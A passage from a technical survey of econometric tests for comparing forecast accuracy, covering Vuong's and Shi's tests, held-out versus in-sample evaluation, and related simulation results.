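Vuong's solution for overlapping models has two steps. The analyst first tests whether the variance ω² of the log-likelihood terms is zero, by comparing nω̂² with the critical value of a weighted sum of chi-squares. If this pretest does not reject, the analyst stops and does not reject equal accuracy. Otherwise, the analyst computes the t-ratio and uses normal critical values.

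Vuong argued that the size of the whole procedure is at most the larger of the two steps' nominal levels, as Clark and McCracken (2011) explain in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Overlapping Models*. If the models are equivalent, the procedure can reject only when the pretest wrongly rejects. If they are distinct but equally accurate, the t-ratio is approximately normal and the second step has the right size. The argument is valid in the limit for any fixed series, but it can require a very large sample when the models are nearly equivalent.

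In the running example, the pretest makes no difference near white noise because it rejects whenever the t-ratio is significant. The pretest rejects at the 5% level when n(r₁² + r₂²) exceeds 5.99, while the t-ratio can reach 1.96 only when the same quantity exceeds 15.4.

McElroy points out that V̂ could also be used to test whether the models are equivalent. But its limiting distribution is complicated, so an analyst would probably have to approximate it by refitting both models to many shorter stretches of the data.

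### The bias towards the larger model

In the running example, the test rejects too rarely when the models are nearly equivalent, but in other comparisons it rejects much too often. Shi (2015), in *A nondegenerate Vuong test*, compared two regressions on 1,000 independent observations, one with 15 predictors and the other with one predictor not among them. Each set of predictors contributed the same amount, a², to the variance of the outcome, so the models were equally accurate. With a = 0, the models were equivalent, and a nominal 5% test without a pretest rejected 31% of the time. With a = 0.125, it rejected 14% of the time, with or without the pretest.

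The cause is a bias in the log-likelihood difference L. Fitting a coefficient raises a correct model's maximised log-likelihood by half a unit on average, even if the true coefficient is zero. The larger model has 14 more coefficients, so its average advantage is about 7. This bias is negligible when L fluctuates by much more than 7, but with a = 0.125 the main source of variation in L has a standard deviation of only 5.6. On average, nω̂² is about 47, so the t-ratio is centred near 7/√47, or 1.0, instead of zero.

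The pretest fails because it tests only whether the variance is zero. It correctly rejects that hypothesis here, since 47 is well above the critical value of about 26, but the normal approximation also requires the variance to be large compared with the bias. Shi proves that as the number of coefficients grows, the size of Vuong's test can approach 100%, with or without the pretest.

The AR(1) and the gapped AR(2) each have one coefficient to estimate, so near white noise their biases cancel. The main remaining bias is in the test statistic's denominator. *A nondegenerate Vuong test and post selection confidence intervals for semi/nonparametric models* (Liao and Shi, 2020) shows that the usual variance estimate is too large when the models are nearly equivalent, which tends to make the test conservative. When the series is white noise, for instance, n LR has a variance of 4, but nV̂ averages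 8.

Two models with the same number of coefficients can have different biases. In another of Shi's examples, each model estimates one mean and assumes that both variables have variance 1, but the first variable's variance is actually 25. Fitting the first variable's mean raises the log-likelihood by 12.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the other mean. The test without a pretest rejected a true null hypothesis up to about 12% of the time at each of the three sample sizes Shi tried. The true means that gave the highest rejection rate changed as the sample grew.

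### Shi's corrected test

Shi corrects both the numerator and the denominator. Let wⱼ be the weights in the limit of 2L when the models are equivalent, with positive weights favouring model 1. The corrected statistic is

(L − ½Σŵⱼ) / √(nω̂² + cΣŵⱼ²).

The numerator subtracts the estimated bias. For correct models, this is half a unit per extra coefficient, half of what AIC subtracts from the log-likelihood. AIC subtracts more because it estimates how well the fitted models would predict new data, whereas Vuong's null hypothesis concerns the models at their pseudo-true values.

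The constant c keeps the denominator away from zero, because a denominator that is very small by chance can produce a huge t-ratio. The t-ratio's distribution still depends on quantities that can't be estimated precisely from the data. Shi therefore simulates the critical value for many possible values of these quantities and uses the largest critical value. The recommended c keeps it within about 0.1 of the normal critical value.

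The table shows some of Shi's simulations with 250 observations and a nominal level of 5%. The smaller model has one predictor. The first two rows give the total rejection rate when the models are equally accurate, and the other rows show how often each test rejected in favor of the better model. Schennach and Wilhelm proposed the split-sample test.

| Better model | Predictors in larger model | Vuong, no pretest | Vuong, pretest | Split-sample | Shi |
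|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9 | 8% | 8% | 7% | 3% |
| Neither | 19 | 28% | 19% | 19% | 2% |
| Smaller | 9 | 17% | 16% | 12% | 43% |
| Smaller | 19 | 2% | 2% | 3% | 34% |
| Larger | 9 | 90% | 79% | 45% | 40% |
| Larger | 19 | 99% | 43% | 70% | 34% |

Vuong's test looks powerful when the larger model is better, but much of that apparent power comes from its bias toward the larger model. Shi's test has similar power whichever model is better.

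The correction can change a conclusion. Shi reanalysed three models of voter turnout in 363 Texas referendums on liquor laws. The best two had log-likelihoods of 748.6 and 706.4. Vuong's test of these two gave a p-value of 0.037, and the corrected test gave 0.136. For the second and third models, the correction reduced the p-value from 0.105 to 0.073.

Shi's proof assumes independent observations. Bravo (2022), in *Misspecified semiparametric model selection with weakly dependent observations*, extends both Vuong's pretest procedure and Shi's correction to time series, for models defined by conditions on averages instead of full likelihoods. Bravo still considers the pretest procedure useful because it is simpler and the bias may be negligible when the models have similar numbers of parameters. Many comparisons of small ARIMA models meet this condition. For incorrect models, however, comparing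 the estimated weights is better than relying on the number of coefficients.

### Splitting the sample, or using many parameters

Schennach and Wilhelm's test keeps the variance positive by estimating the log-likelihood difference from a split sample. It uses normal critical values and is as easy to apply as Vuong's t-ratio. But the extra variation reduces power. In the example with two means, the split-sample test needed about twice as large a true mean as Shi's test to reject half the time. In the regression example, Shi raised the sample size from 100 to 500 and shrank the smaller model's advantage proportionally. The split-sample test's power fell from 20% to 9%, while the power of Shi's test hardly changed.

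Liao and Shi avoid simulated critical values in a different way. They keep Shi's numerator but replace nω̂² in the denominator with nω̂² − ½Σŵⱼ², subject to a positive minimum. This removes the upward bias in the variance estimate. When the models are equivalent, the numerator is a weighted sum of many independent chi-square variables, each minus its mean. With enough of them, the sum is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, so the test can use normal critical values.

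The method suits models with many parameters, such as regressions that approximate an unknown curve. Liao and Shi report that it works well in simulations with as few as seven parameters in total. With only two parameters, as in the running example, the normal approximation fails. If the series is white noise, the corrected test at the nominal 5% level still rejects less than 0.1% of the time. The theory also requires independent observations.

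Panel data, which follow many individuals over time, make the bias more serious. In *Model Selection in Panel Data Models*, Hahn, Liao and colleagues (2026) consider models with a separate parameter for each individual or group. With 100 individuals and 100 periods, individual parameters add about 50 to the maximised log-likelihood of a correct model, while parameters for 10 groups add about 5. If each log-likelihood term has a standard deviation of 0.6, as in an earlier example, L has a standard deviation of 60, and the difference of 45 is about three-quarters of that.

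When the numbers of individuals and periods grow in proportion, the bias grows at the same rate as the standard deviation, so it does not become negligible. Vuong's original test is therefore invalid here even when the models are clearly distinct. Hahn and colleagues subtract an estimate of the bias from each log-likelihood. For nested or overlapping models, the main terms of the two log-likelihoods may cancel, and the estimation errors in the individual parameters then also determine the variance. Hahn and colleagues' standard error allows for this case, so the analyst does not need to know whether it applies.

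### Held-out forecasts

The variance can also be zero when an analyst compares forecasts of held-out data. Clark and McCracken study two regressions that share some predictors and each have others of their own. If none of the unshared predictors is useful, both models converge to the same regression. The loss differences then come only from errors in the estimated coefficients.

When the analyst re-estimates the coefficients before every forecast, the t-ratio converges to a ratio of integrals of Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of a random walk. This limiting distribution depends on the ratio of forecasts to earlier observations, the number of extra predictors, and the variances and correlations of the predictors and errors.

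Clark and McCracken obtain critical values from a bootstrap. They fit the regression on only the shared predictors and add artificial errors to its fitted values to create an artificial series. Each artificial error is a residual from the regression on all the predictors, multiplied by a random normal number. They calculate the t-ratio for many of these series.

The limit is normal if the held-out period is short compared with the earlier data. The estimated coefficients then hardly change during the forecast period, and they are independent of the later shocks. Given those coefficients, the average loss difference is approximately normal with a variance the analyst can estimate. In the in-sample case, by contrast, the same random autocorrelations determine both the estimates and the losses.

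In the running example, if the series is white noise and the analyst fits on R observations and tests on P, the t-ratio has a normal limit with variance 1 + P/(4R). The P/(4R) term comes from the squares of the estimated coefficients, which shift every loss difference in the same direction on average. When P equals R, a nominal 5% test rejects 8% of the time. This seems to contradict Clark and McCracken, who say that the limit is also standard normal for longer held-out periods if the analyst estimates the coefficients only once.

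In practice, the analyst does not know whether the models are equivalent. Clark and McCracken propose either a pretest like Vuong's or a single test that uses the more extreme of the normal and bootstrap critical values. When the models are equivalent and the nominal level is 10%, the pretest procedure rejects about 1% of the time, because the pretest rejects in about a tenth of samples and the t-ratio rejects in about a tenth of those. With 100 earlier observations, the single test rejects 8.7% of the time with 20 forecasts and 3.6% with 200. The two procedures have similar power when one model is clearly better. With 50 earlier observations and 200 forecasts, both detect the difference about 86% of the time.

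Pitarakis (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments*, keeps the variance positive by averaging the two models' squared errors over different periods. For example, the analyst might average the smaller model's errors over the first 90 of 100 held-out periods and the larger model's over all 100. If the models are equivalent, their errors are the same in the limit, but the averages still differ because one includes ten more periods. For independent errors, the limiting variance is

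Var(u²) × |λ₂ − λ₁| / (λ₁λ₂),

where u is the common error and λ₁ and λ₂ are the fractions of the held-out data used for the two models. With fractions of 0.9 and 1 and standard normal errors, this is 0.22, so the standard error with 100 forecasts is 0.047.

The test uses normal critical values and allows for highly persistent predictors and for large errors that come in runs. It is most powerful when both fractions are close to 1. However, the analyst must choose the fractions, and a change in the size of the shocks near the end of the sample could look like a difference between the models.

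Pitarakis (2023), in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*, proposes a test that avoids discarding data and covers longer horizons. The null hypothesis is that the larger model's forecast adds nothing useful to the smaller model's, which means that the forecast errors e₁ and e₂ satisfy E[e₁²] = E[e₁e₂].

The test estimates the first expected value by an ordinary average and the second by the mean of two subsample averages. If the subsamples contain 40 and 60 of 100 errors, each product has a weight of 1/80 in the smaller subsample and 1/120 in the larger, compared with 1/100 in the ordinary average. This difference in weights keeps the variance above zero. Both of Pitarakis's tests are for nested models, so they do not apply to pairs such as the AR(1) and the gapped AR(2).

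*Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) covers nested, overlapping and distinct models with a single test. The test adds random noise with standard deviation η to √P times the average loss difference, then divides the sum by its estimated standard deviation, which includes about η² in the variance for the noise. If the models are equivalent, most of the variation comes from the noise, and the ratio is approximately standard normal. If the models are distinct, the noise becomes negligible because η shrinks as the sample grows. Hsu and Shi had used similar noise for independent data. The 2024 version allows for time series, models that miss some of the correlation in the data, and many loss functions.

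The noise reduces power. If the loss difference has a limiting standard deviation of 1.24 and η is 0.5, the combined standard deviation is 1.34, and a true difference in accuracy produces a t-ratio about 7% smaller on average. Corradi and colleagues choose η from the data to balance this loss of power against errors in size.

The result also depends on the random numbers. If the models are equivalent, about 5% of researchers who run a 5% test on the same data will reject. Corradi and colleagues suggest that an analyst who dislikes this can repeat the test with several independent sets of random numbers and reject only if every repetition rejects. With three repetitions and equivalent models, the rejection rate falls from 5% to about 0.01%, so the test is again very conservative near equivalence.

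## Testing on the fitting sample or on held-out data

An analyst with 100 observations can fit two models to all of them and compare the in-sample errors, as McElroy and Findley do. The analyst can also fit the models to the first 50 and compare their forecasts of the last 50. Both designs can test the same null hypothesis, but held-out forecasts can also test a different one.

### What each design estimates

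The average in-sample loss difference estimates the gap in expected loss between the two models at their pseudo-true parameter values. Estimation error affects the precision of this estimate, but it isn't part of the hypothesis.

In a held-out comparison, the analyst uses the first R observations for estimation and forecasts the remaining P. Under the fixed scheme, the analyst estimates the coefficients once, from those R observations. Under the recursive scheme, the analyst re-estimates them before every forecast using all the data so far. The rolling scheme does the same using only the latest R observations.

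Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, distinguish two hypotheses that out-of-sample forecasts can test. The population-level hypothesis is that the models are equally accurate at their pseudo-true parameter values, which is also the hypothesis tested in-sample. The finite-sample hypothesis is that the models are equally accurate when they forecast with estimated coefficients, so errors in those estimates count toward each model's forecast error.

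*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2020) gives an example in which the finite-sample and population-level hypotheses differ. A series has mean c and independent shocks with variance 1. One forecast is the average of the last m values and has a mean squared error of 1 + 1/m. The other is always zero and has a mean squared error of 1 + c². With m = 25 and c = 0.2, both mean squared errors are 1.04, so the finite-sample hypothesis of equal accuracy is true. The population-level hypothesis is false because, with unlimited data, the average would converge to 0.2 and its mean squared error to 1.

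The finite-sample comparison is relevant for forecasting with 25 observations, and the population-level comparison for finding out whether the mean is zero.

### West's variance

West (1996) derived the limiting distribution of held-out comparisons under the population-level hypothesis. Multiplied by √P, the average loss difference has a normal limit with variance

Ω = S_ff + 2λ_fh F B S_hf + λ_hh F B S_hh B′F′.

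S_ff is the long-run variance of the loss differences at the pseudo-true coefficients. For squared errors and a Gaussian series, it equals V_c. F is the gradient of the expected loss difference, and B S_hh B′ is the large-sample variance of the scaled coefficient estimates. The last term therefore comes from estimation error, and the middle term from the covariance of that error with the loss differences. The in-sample variance V has the same three components, but here their weights depend on the scheme and on the ratio a = P/R.

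| Scheme | λ_fh | λ_hh |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 1 − ln(1 + a)/a | 2 − 2 ln(1 + a)/a |
| Rolling, a ≤ 1 | a/2 | a − a²/3 |
| Rolling, a > 1 | 1 − 1/(2a) | 1 − 1/(3a) |
| Fixed | 0 | a |
| In-sample | 1 | 1 |

The fixed scheme has no covariance term because the estimates and the loss differences come from separate stretches of data. Its estimation term grows with a because the same coefficient error affects all P forecasts.

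In the earlier two-step comparison of an AR(1) and an MA(1) on an MA(1) series, the three components were 0.206, −0.161 and 0.064. With 100 observations split equally, West's formula gives the following results.

| Scheme | Limiting variance | Evaluated observations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 0.196 | 50 | 0.063 |
| Rolling | 0.168 | 50 | 0.058 |
| Fixed | 0.270 | 50 | 0.073 |
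| In-sample | 0.109 | 100 | 0.033 |

The in-sample standard error is roughly half the others. It is based on twice as many loss differences, and in this example estimation error offsets more of the other chance variation when both come from the same data.

Clark and McCracken list three cases in which Ω reduces to S_ff. In the first, P is small relative to R, so estimation error is small compared with the variation in the few loss differences. In the second, F is zero, as it is when the analyst fits the models by minimising the same loss that the test uses. In the third, the other terms in Ω cancel, which can happen under the recursive scheme because λ_hh is always twice λ_fh. They cancel, for example, in a test of whether the forecast errors from a model with an intercept average zero. An in-sample version of that test would be useless, since least-squares residuals from such a model always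 average exactly zero.

One-step comparisons of squared error fall into the second case, so Ω, V and V_c are equal. In the running example, the standard error is 0.124 with all 100 observations and 0.175 with 50 held out. If the true gap were 0.3 and the limiting standard deviation stayed the same, holding out half the data would reduce the power of a 5% test from 68% to 40%.

West's theory requires Ω to be positive, which rules out nested models that forecast equally well. It also assumes that the number of coefficients stays fixed as the sample grows. Clark and McCracken cite work by Anatolyev (2007) in which the limiting distribution becomes much more complicated when the number of coefficients grows with the sample, even under the fixed scheme.

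### Forecasts from a fixed window

Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test the finite-sample hypothesis instead. They keep the estimation window at a fixed length while the number of forecasts grows, so the coefficient estimates never converge and estimation error remains part of what the test compares.

If the window grew without limit, the finite-sample hypothesis would become the population-level one. A larger model with even one useful extra coefficient would eventually forecast more accurately, even if a short sample estimated that coefficient badly. With a fixed window, the smaller model's bias can exactly balance the larger model's estimation error, as in the example with c = 0.2.

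The fixed window also solves the zero-variance problem. The forecasts from two nested models differ as long as their estimates contain error, so the loss differences vary even if the extra coefficients are truly zero. The approach covers nested and nonnested models and almost any estimation method, but not the recursive scheme. Clark and McCracken note that little simulation evidence exists on how large P must be relative to R.

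Giacomini and White's main null hypothesis is that the expected loss difference is zero in every period, given the information available when the analyst makes the forecasts. This is a stronger condition than equal accuracy on average. When current information does help predict which forecast will be better, they propose using it to choose the forecast for the next date.

Zhu and Timmermann show that this conditional hypothesis can hardly ever be true. With forecasts f₁ and f₂ of the value y, the squared-error loss difference factors as

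(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = (f₁ − f₂)(f₁ + f₂ − 2y).

Both forecasts are known in advance. When they differ, their expected losses are equal only if the expected value of y is halfway between them.

In the example, the expected value is always 0.2 and one forecast is always zero, so the 25-period average would have to equal 0.4 in every period for the two forecasts to always have the same expected squared error. The zero forecast's expected squared error is always 1.04. The average's is 1.01 when it equals 0.3 and 1.09 when it equals 0.5, so the current average shows which forecast is likely to do better.

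The hypothesis also fails whenever the best forecast depends on data older than the window, because the point halfway between the two forecasts depends only on data inside it. It therefore fails for all invertible moving averages, including the MA(2) series in the running example. Zhu and Timmermann concentrate on tests that condition on all past data, but Giacomini and White also allow tests that condition on less. With no conditioning information, the hypothesis is that the two forecasts are equally accurate on average, which can be true.

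But a test of equal accuracy on average needs a different standard error. Under the conditional hypothesis, loss differences in different periods are uncorrelated, so Giacomini and White's simplest statistic ignores their autocovariances. In the example with normal shocks, the statistic's limiting variance is 0.53 instead of 1, and a nominal 5% test rejects only 0.7% of the time. With skewed shocks, the test can reject far too often. Zhu and Timmermann simulated 1,000 forecasts from 10-period averages, with average accuracy truly equal and a nominal level of 5%.

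| Skewness of shocks | Giacomini–White | Diebold–Mariano, Bartlett weights | Block t-test, 2 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.75 | 5.4% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| −6.2 | 19.3% | 12.6% | 5.1% |
| −33.5 | 50.5% | 33.6% | 7.9% |

Zhu and Timmermann recommend the block t-test for rolling-window forecasts. They prove that it is valid in large samples if the loss differences are stationary with mean zero and their autocorrelation dies out quickly enough. They report the test's size but not its power. With two blocks, the t distribution has one degree of freedom and the critical value is 12.7, so the test probably has little power.

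Recursive forecasts also cause problems. In another of their examples, two forecasts of white noise are equally accurate in every period, but the Giacomini–White statistic does not have a normal limit. A nominal 5% test rejects 23% of the time if the forecasts start a tenth of the way through the sample, and 16% of the time if they start halfway.

### The case for using all the data

Diebold argues in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that researchers comparing models should normally use the full sample. The Diebold–Mariano test takes forecast errors as given, which suits surveys, market prices and other forecasts with no known model behind them. If the analyst knows the models, splitting the sample discards information.

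Diebold supports this with standard results. For two nested linear regressions with normal errors, the best test is the F-test, which uses full-sample residuals. Bayesian comparisons use the probability of all the data under each model. Information criteria also use the full sample, and for Gaussian regressions with k coefficients and n observations, they multiply the in-sample mean squared error by a penalty:

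AIC: e^(2k/n), and SIC: n^(k/n).

SIC, the Schwarz criterion, penalises coefficients more heavily than AIC. With 100 observations and 10 coefficients, the penalty factor is 1.22 for AIC and 1.58 for SIC. In the opening example, where the average squared errors were 1.10 and 1.25, the first model would have the lower AIC unless it had at least seven more coefficients than the second.

Not all of these results apply when both models are incorrect and neither nests the other. The F-test assumes that the larger model is correct, and Diebold acknowledges that the Bayesian argument implicitly assumes that one of the models is correct. In that case, Diebold bases his recommendation on the tests of Vuong and of Rivers and Vuong, which use all the data but have no comparable proof of optimality.

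In economics, a variable often seems to predict another in-sample but not out of sample. Many researchers take this as a sign that the in-sample result is spurious. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, point out that t-tests and F-tests already allow for the improvement in fit that an irrelevant variable produces. With suitable critical values, in-sample and held-out tests both have the right size in large samples, so the pattern may only mean that the held-out test has less power.

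They checked this for a regression with an intercept and one persistent predictor. They made the predictor's coefficient shrink in proportion to 1/√n so that power stayed below 100%. The estimation period was 30% to 70% of the sample. For every coefficient and split they tried, the in-sample tests had more power than all four held-out tests, which compared mean squared errors or checked whether one forecast added information to the other.

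Inoue and Kilian state that their results for nested models do not cover nonnested ones. Holding out data still leaves fewer observations for the test when the models are nonnested, and the fall in power from 68% to 40% illustrates the effect. However, an in-sample t-ratio for nonnested models can favour the larger model, so it does not share the F-test's good size.

*Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* connects the two designs directly, and part of its theory does cover nonnested regressions. Let D(n) be model 1's total squared in-sample error minus model 2's when both are fitted to the first n observations. Under the recursive scheme, the total held-out loss difference is approximately

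D(n) − D(R) + (κ₁ − κ₂) log(n/R).

Estimating the coefficients from t observations adds about κ/t to the expected squared forecast error, which sums to about κ log(n/R) over the held-out period. For one-step forecasts from a correct model with independent shocks, κ is the number of coefficients times the shock variance.

In the running example, κ is 1.177 for both models, so the last term disappears. The held-out comparison is then the full-sample comparison minus the contribution of the first R observations. Suppose model 1's total squared in-sample error is lower than model 2's by 15 when both are fitted to all 100 observations, and by 7 when both are fitted to the first 50. Then the total squared error of its recursive forecasts of the last 50 should be lower by about 8.

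For nested models, the held-out statistic is approximately the difference between two Wald statistics that test whether the larger model's extra coefficients are zero. The first uses the full sample, and the second uses only the first R observations. Subtracting the second lowers the test's power. Starting the forecasts three-quarters of the way through the sample, instead of one-quarter, reduces power as much as discarding 42% of the data.

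### The case for holding data back

The most familiar objection to in-sample errors is that they are too small. If a correct regression has k coefficients and shocks of variance 1, its average squared error is 1 − k/n on the n observations used to fit it and 1 + k/n on a new sample with the same predictor values. With 10 coefficients and 100 observations, the two averages are 0.90 and 1.10. This is why the forecasting textbook quoted earlier warns against judging accuracy by in-sample errors.

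The bias matters most when an analyst needs to know how large the errors are. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026) examines methods that turn past errors into a range of likely outcomes. It notes that using in-sample errors is computationally simpler but relies on the strong assumption that their distribution is close enough to that of out-of-sample errors.

A test between two models uses only the difference in their errors, but that difference is still biased towards the larger model, as described in the previous section. With 100 observations, if one model has 10 more coefficients than the other, the bias in the average loss difference is about 0.1, compared with a standard error of 0.124 in the running example. The corrections in that section help with moderately large models. But a regression with as many coefficients as observations usually fits the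 data perfectly, so its in-sample errors can't be used to judge how well it forecasts.

Searching over many models is a separate problem. In *Comment*, their 2015 reply to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann consider it the main reason to hold data back. They simulated 50 observations of pure noise and a pool of K irrelevant predictors. A searcher tries every regression with exactly k of these predictors, reports the best one, and counts it as a success if it reduces the total squared error by more than the 5% critical value of a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom.

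With k = 1, each predictor succeeds 5% of the time in-sample, so the best of 25 succeeds 72% of the time. On an independent sample, a single predictor succeeds about 0.6% of the time, and the best of 25 about 15%. With k = 4, reaching a 5% chance of success out of sample requires a pool of 20 predictors, or 4,845 regressions.

Inoue and Kilian argue that held-out data do not, in principle, protect against a search over models, because a researcher who sees the held-out results can try another model and run the comparison again. They propose using critical values that allow for the search, for both in-sample and held-out tests. When they used such values for two candidate predictors, the one-sided in-sample t-test still had the most power, but the F-test did not always have more power than the recursive tests.

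The protection that Hansen and Timmermann find arises because estimation error makes a larger model forecast worse than a smaller correct one, so the larger model can win only if chance outweighs this disadvantage. They acknowledge that their argument is weaker if the test corrects for the disadvantage. By the same reasoning, the disadvantage should largely cancel between nonnested models of equal size, so held-out data may protect a search among such models much less than these simulations suggest.

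Holding data back also lets the researcher search for the split point that gives the best result. Hansen and Timmermann found that, for simple regressions, doing so can more than quadruple the rejection rate of a 5% test.

Structural change is another reason to look at held-out forecasts, because a full-sample average can hide that a model's forecasts were accurate only in the distant past. Inoue and Kilian reply that in-sample tests often work better under structural change. If a variable has predictive power in only part of the sample, the F-test detects it given enough data, while a held-out test may miss it. They describe one exception, in which the coefficient switches from −c to c exactly halfway through the sample, but regard it as a curiosity.

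A similar reversal is more plausible for nonnested models, because each model may suit a different period. The loss difference can then change sign even if no coefficient does. If model 1 is better by 0.3 in the first half of the sample and worse by 0.3 in the second, the full-sample average will be near zero, even though model 2 is the better choice for the next forecast. Findley's plots can show such a change from in-sample errors, as they did when the ARIMA model's advantage for household appliances stopped growing.

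Diebold accepts that held-out forecasts are useful for studying particular episodes, such as recessions. But if agencies later revise the data, held-out comparisons are realistic only if they use the figures available at the time of each forecast, and Diebold notes that researchers rarely do this. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and held-out results. In their view, a good held-out result is more likely to be spurious if the same model fits poorly in-sample.

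### Choosing a model by significance test

Many forecasters compare models on held-out data and adopt the more complex one only if a test shows it is significantly better. Costantini and Kunst (2011) argue in *On the Usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano Test* that this favours the simpler model too strongly. Choosing the model with the smaller held-out error already works much like using an information criterion such as AIC. In large samples, AIC accepts one unnecessary coefficient about 16% of the time. If an independent 5% test also had to reject equal accuracy, the rate would fall below 1%. The two decisions are not independent in practice, so the real reduction is smaller.

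Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, simulated how using a test to select a model affects the next forecast. They first compared an AR(1) with an ARMA(1,1) on data from ARMA(1,1) processes. With 50 observations, adding a Diebold–Mariano test with bootstrap critical values improved the forecasts when the AR(1) was correct or nearly so, and made them worse otherwise. With 100 observations, the test helped for a much smaller range of processes.

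Their nonnested experiment is closer to the comparisons in earlier sections. The data came from 48 ARMA(2,2) processes, some of them simpler special cases, and the candidate models were an AR(2) and an ARMA(1,1). The analyst chose one of these two models and used it to forecast the next value. Strategies that used a test kept the AR(2) unless the ARMA(1,1) was significantly better. The table shows the mean squared errors of these forecasts, averaged over all 48 processes.

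| Way of choosing | 100 observations | 200 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Always ARMA(1,1) | 1.502 | 1.492 |
| Always AR(2) | 1.189 | 1.201 |
| Smaller held-out error | 1.191 | 1.195 |
| Same, with Diebold–Mariano test | 1.185 | 1.196 |
| Same, with Giacomini–White test | 1.188 | 1.199 |
| AIC, full sample | 1.185 | 1.192 |

With 100 observations, the Diebold–Mariano test reduced the average error by about 0.5%. With 200, it made almost no difference. The small gain depended on using the AR(2) as the default, because it was the better model for most of these processes. For one process where the ARMA(1,1) was correct, using the test with 200 observations raised the mean squared error from 0.986 to 1.040 because it kept the AR(2) too often.

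AIC did at least as well as any other strategy at both sample sizes. Both models have two coefficients, so the penalties cancel and AIC chooses the model with the higher likelihood. In large samples, that is the model with the smaller in-sample error. For these models, comparing in-sample errors therefore worked slightly better than holding out half the data, with or without a test.

The result is less clear when the candidates are more flexible. In a third experiment, the data came from a nonlinear model of US output growth, and the candidates were an autoregression and an ARMA model, each with the number of lags chosen by AIC. With 100 observations, adding the Diebold–Mariano test gave a better forecast than the held-out comparison alone in 123 of 1,000 samples and a worse one in 122. Choosing between the two models by AIC did worse than either strategy.

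The last experiment used a model of UK inflation. Costantini and Kunst write in their conclusion that the test made these forecasts worse, but their table shows the opposite. With 200 observations, the test reduced the mean squared error from 0.191 to 0.183, the same as always using the autoregression. Overall, they judge that adding a significance test does not systematically improve forecasts, which fits the mixed results across the four experiments.
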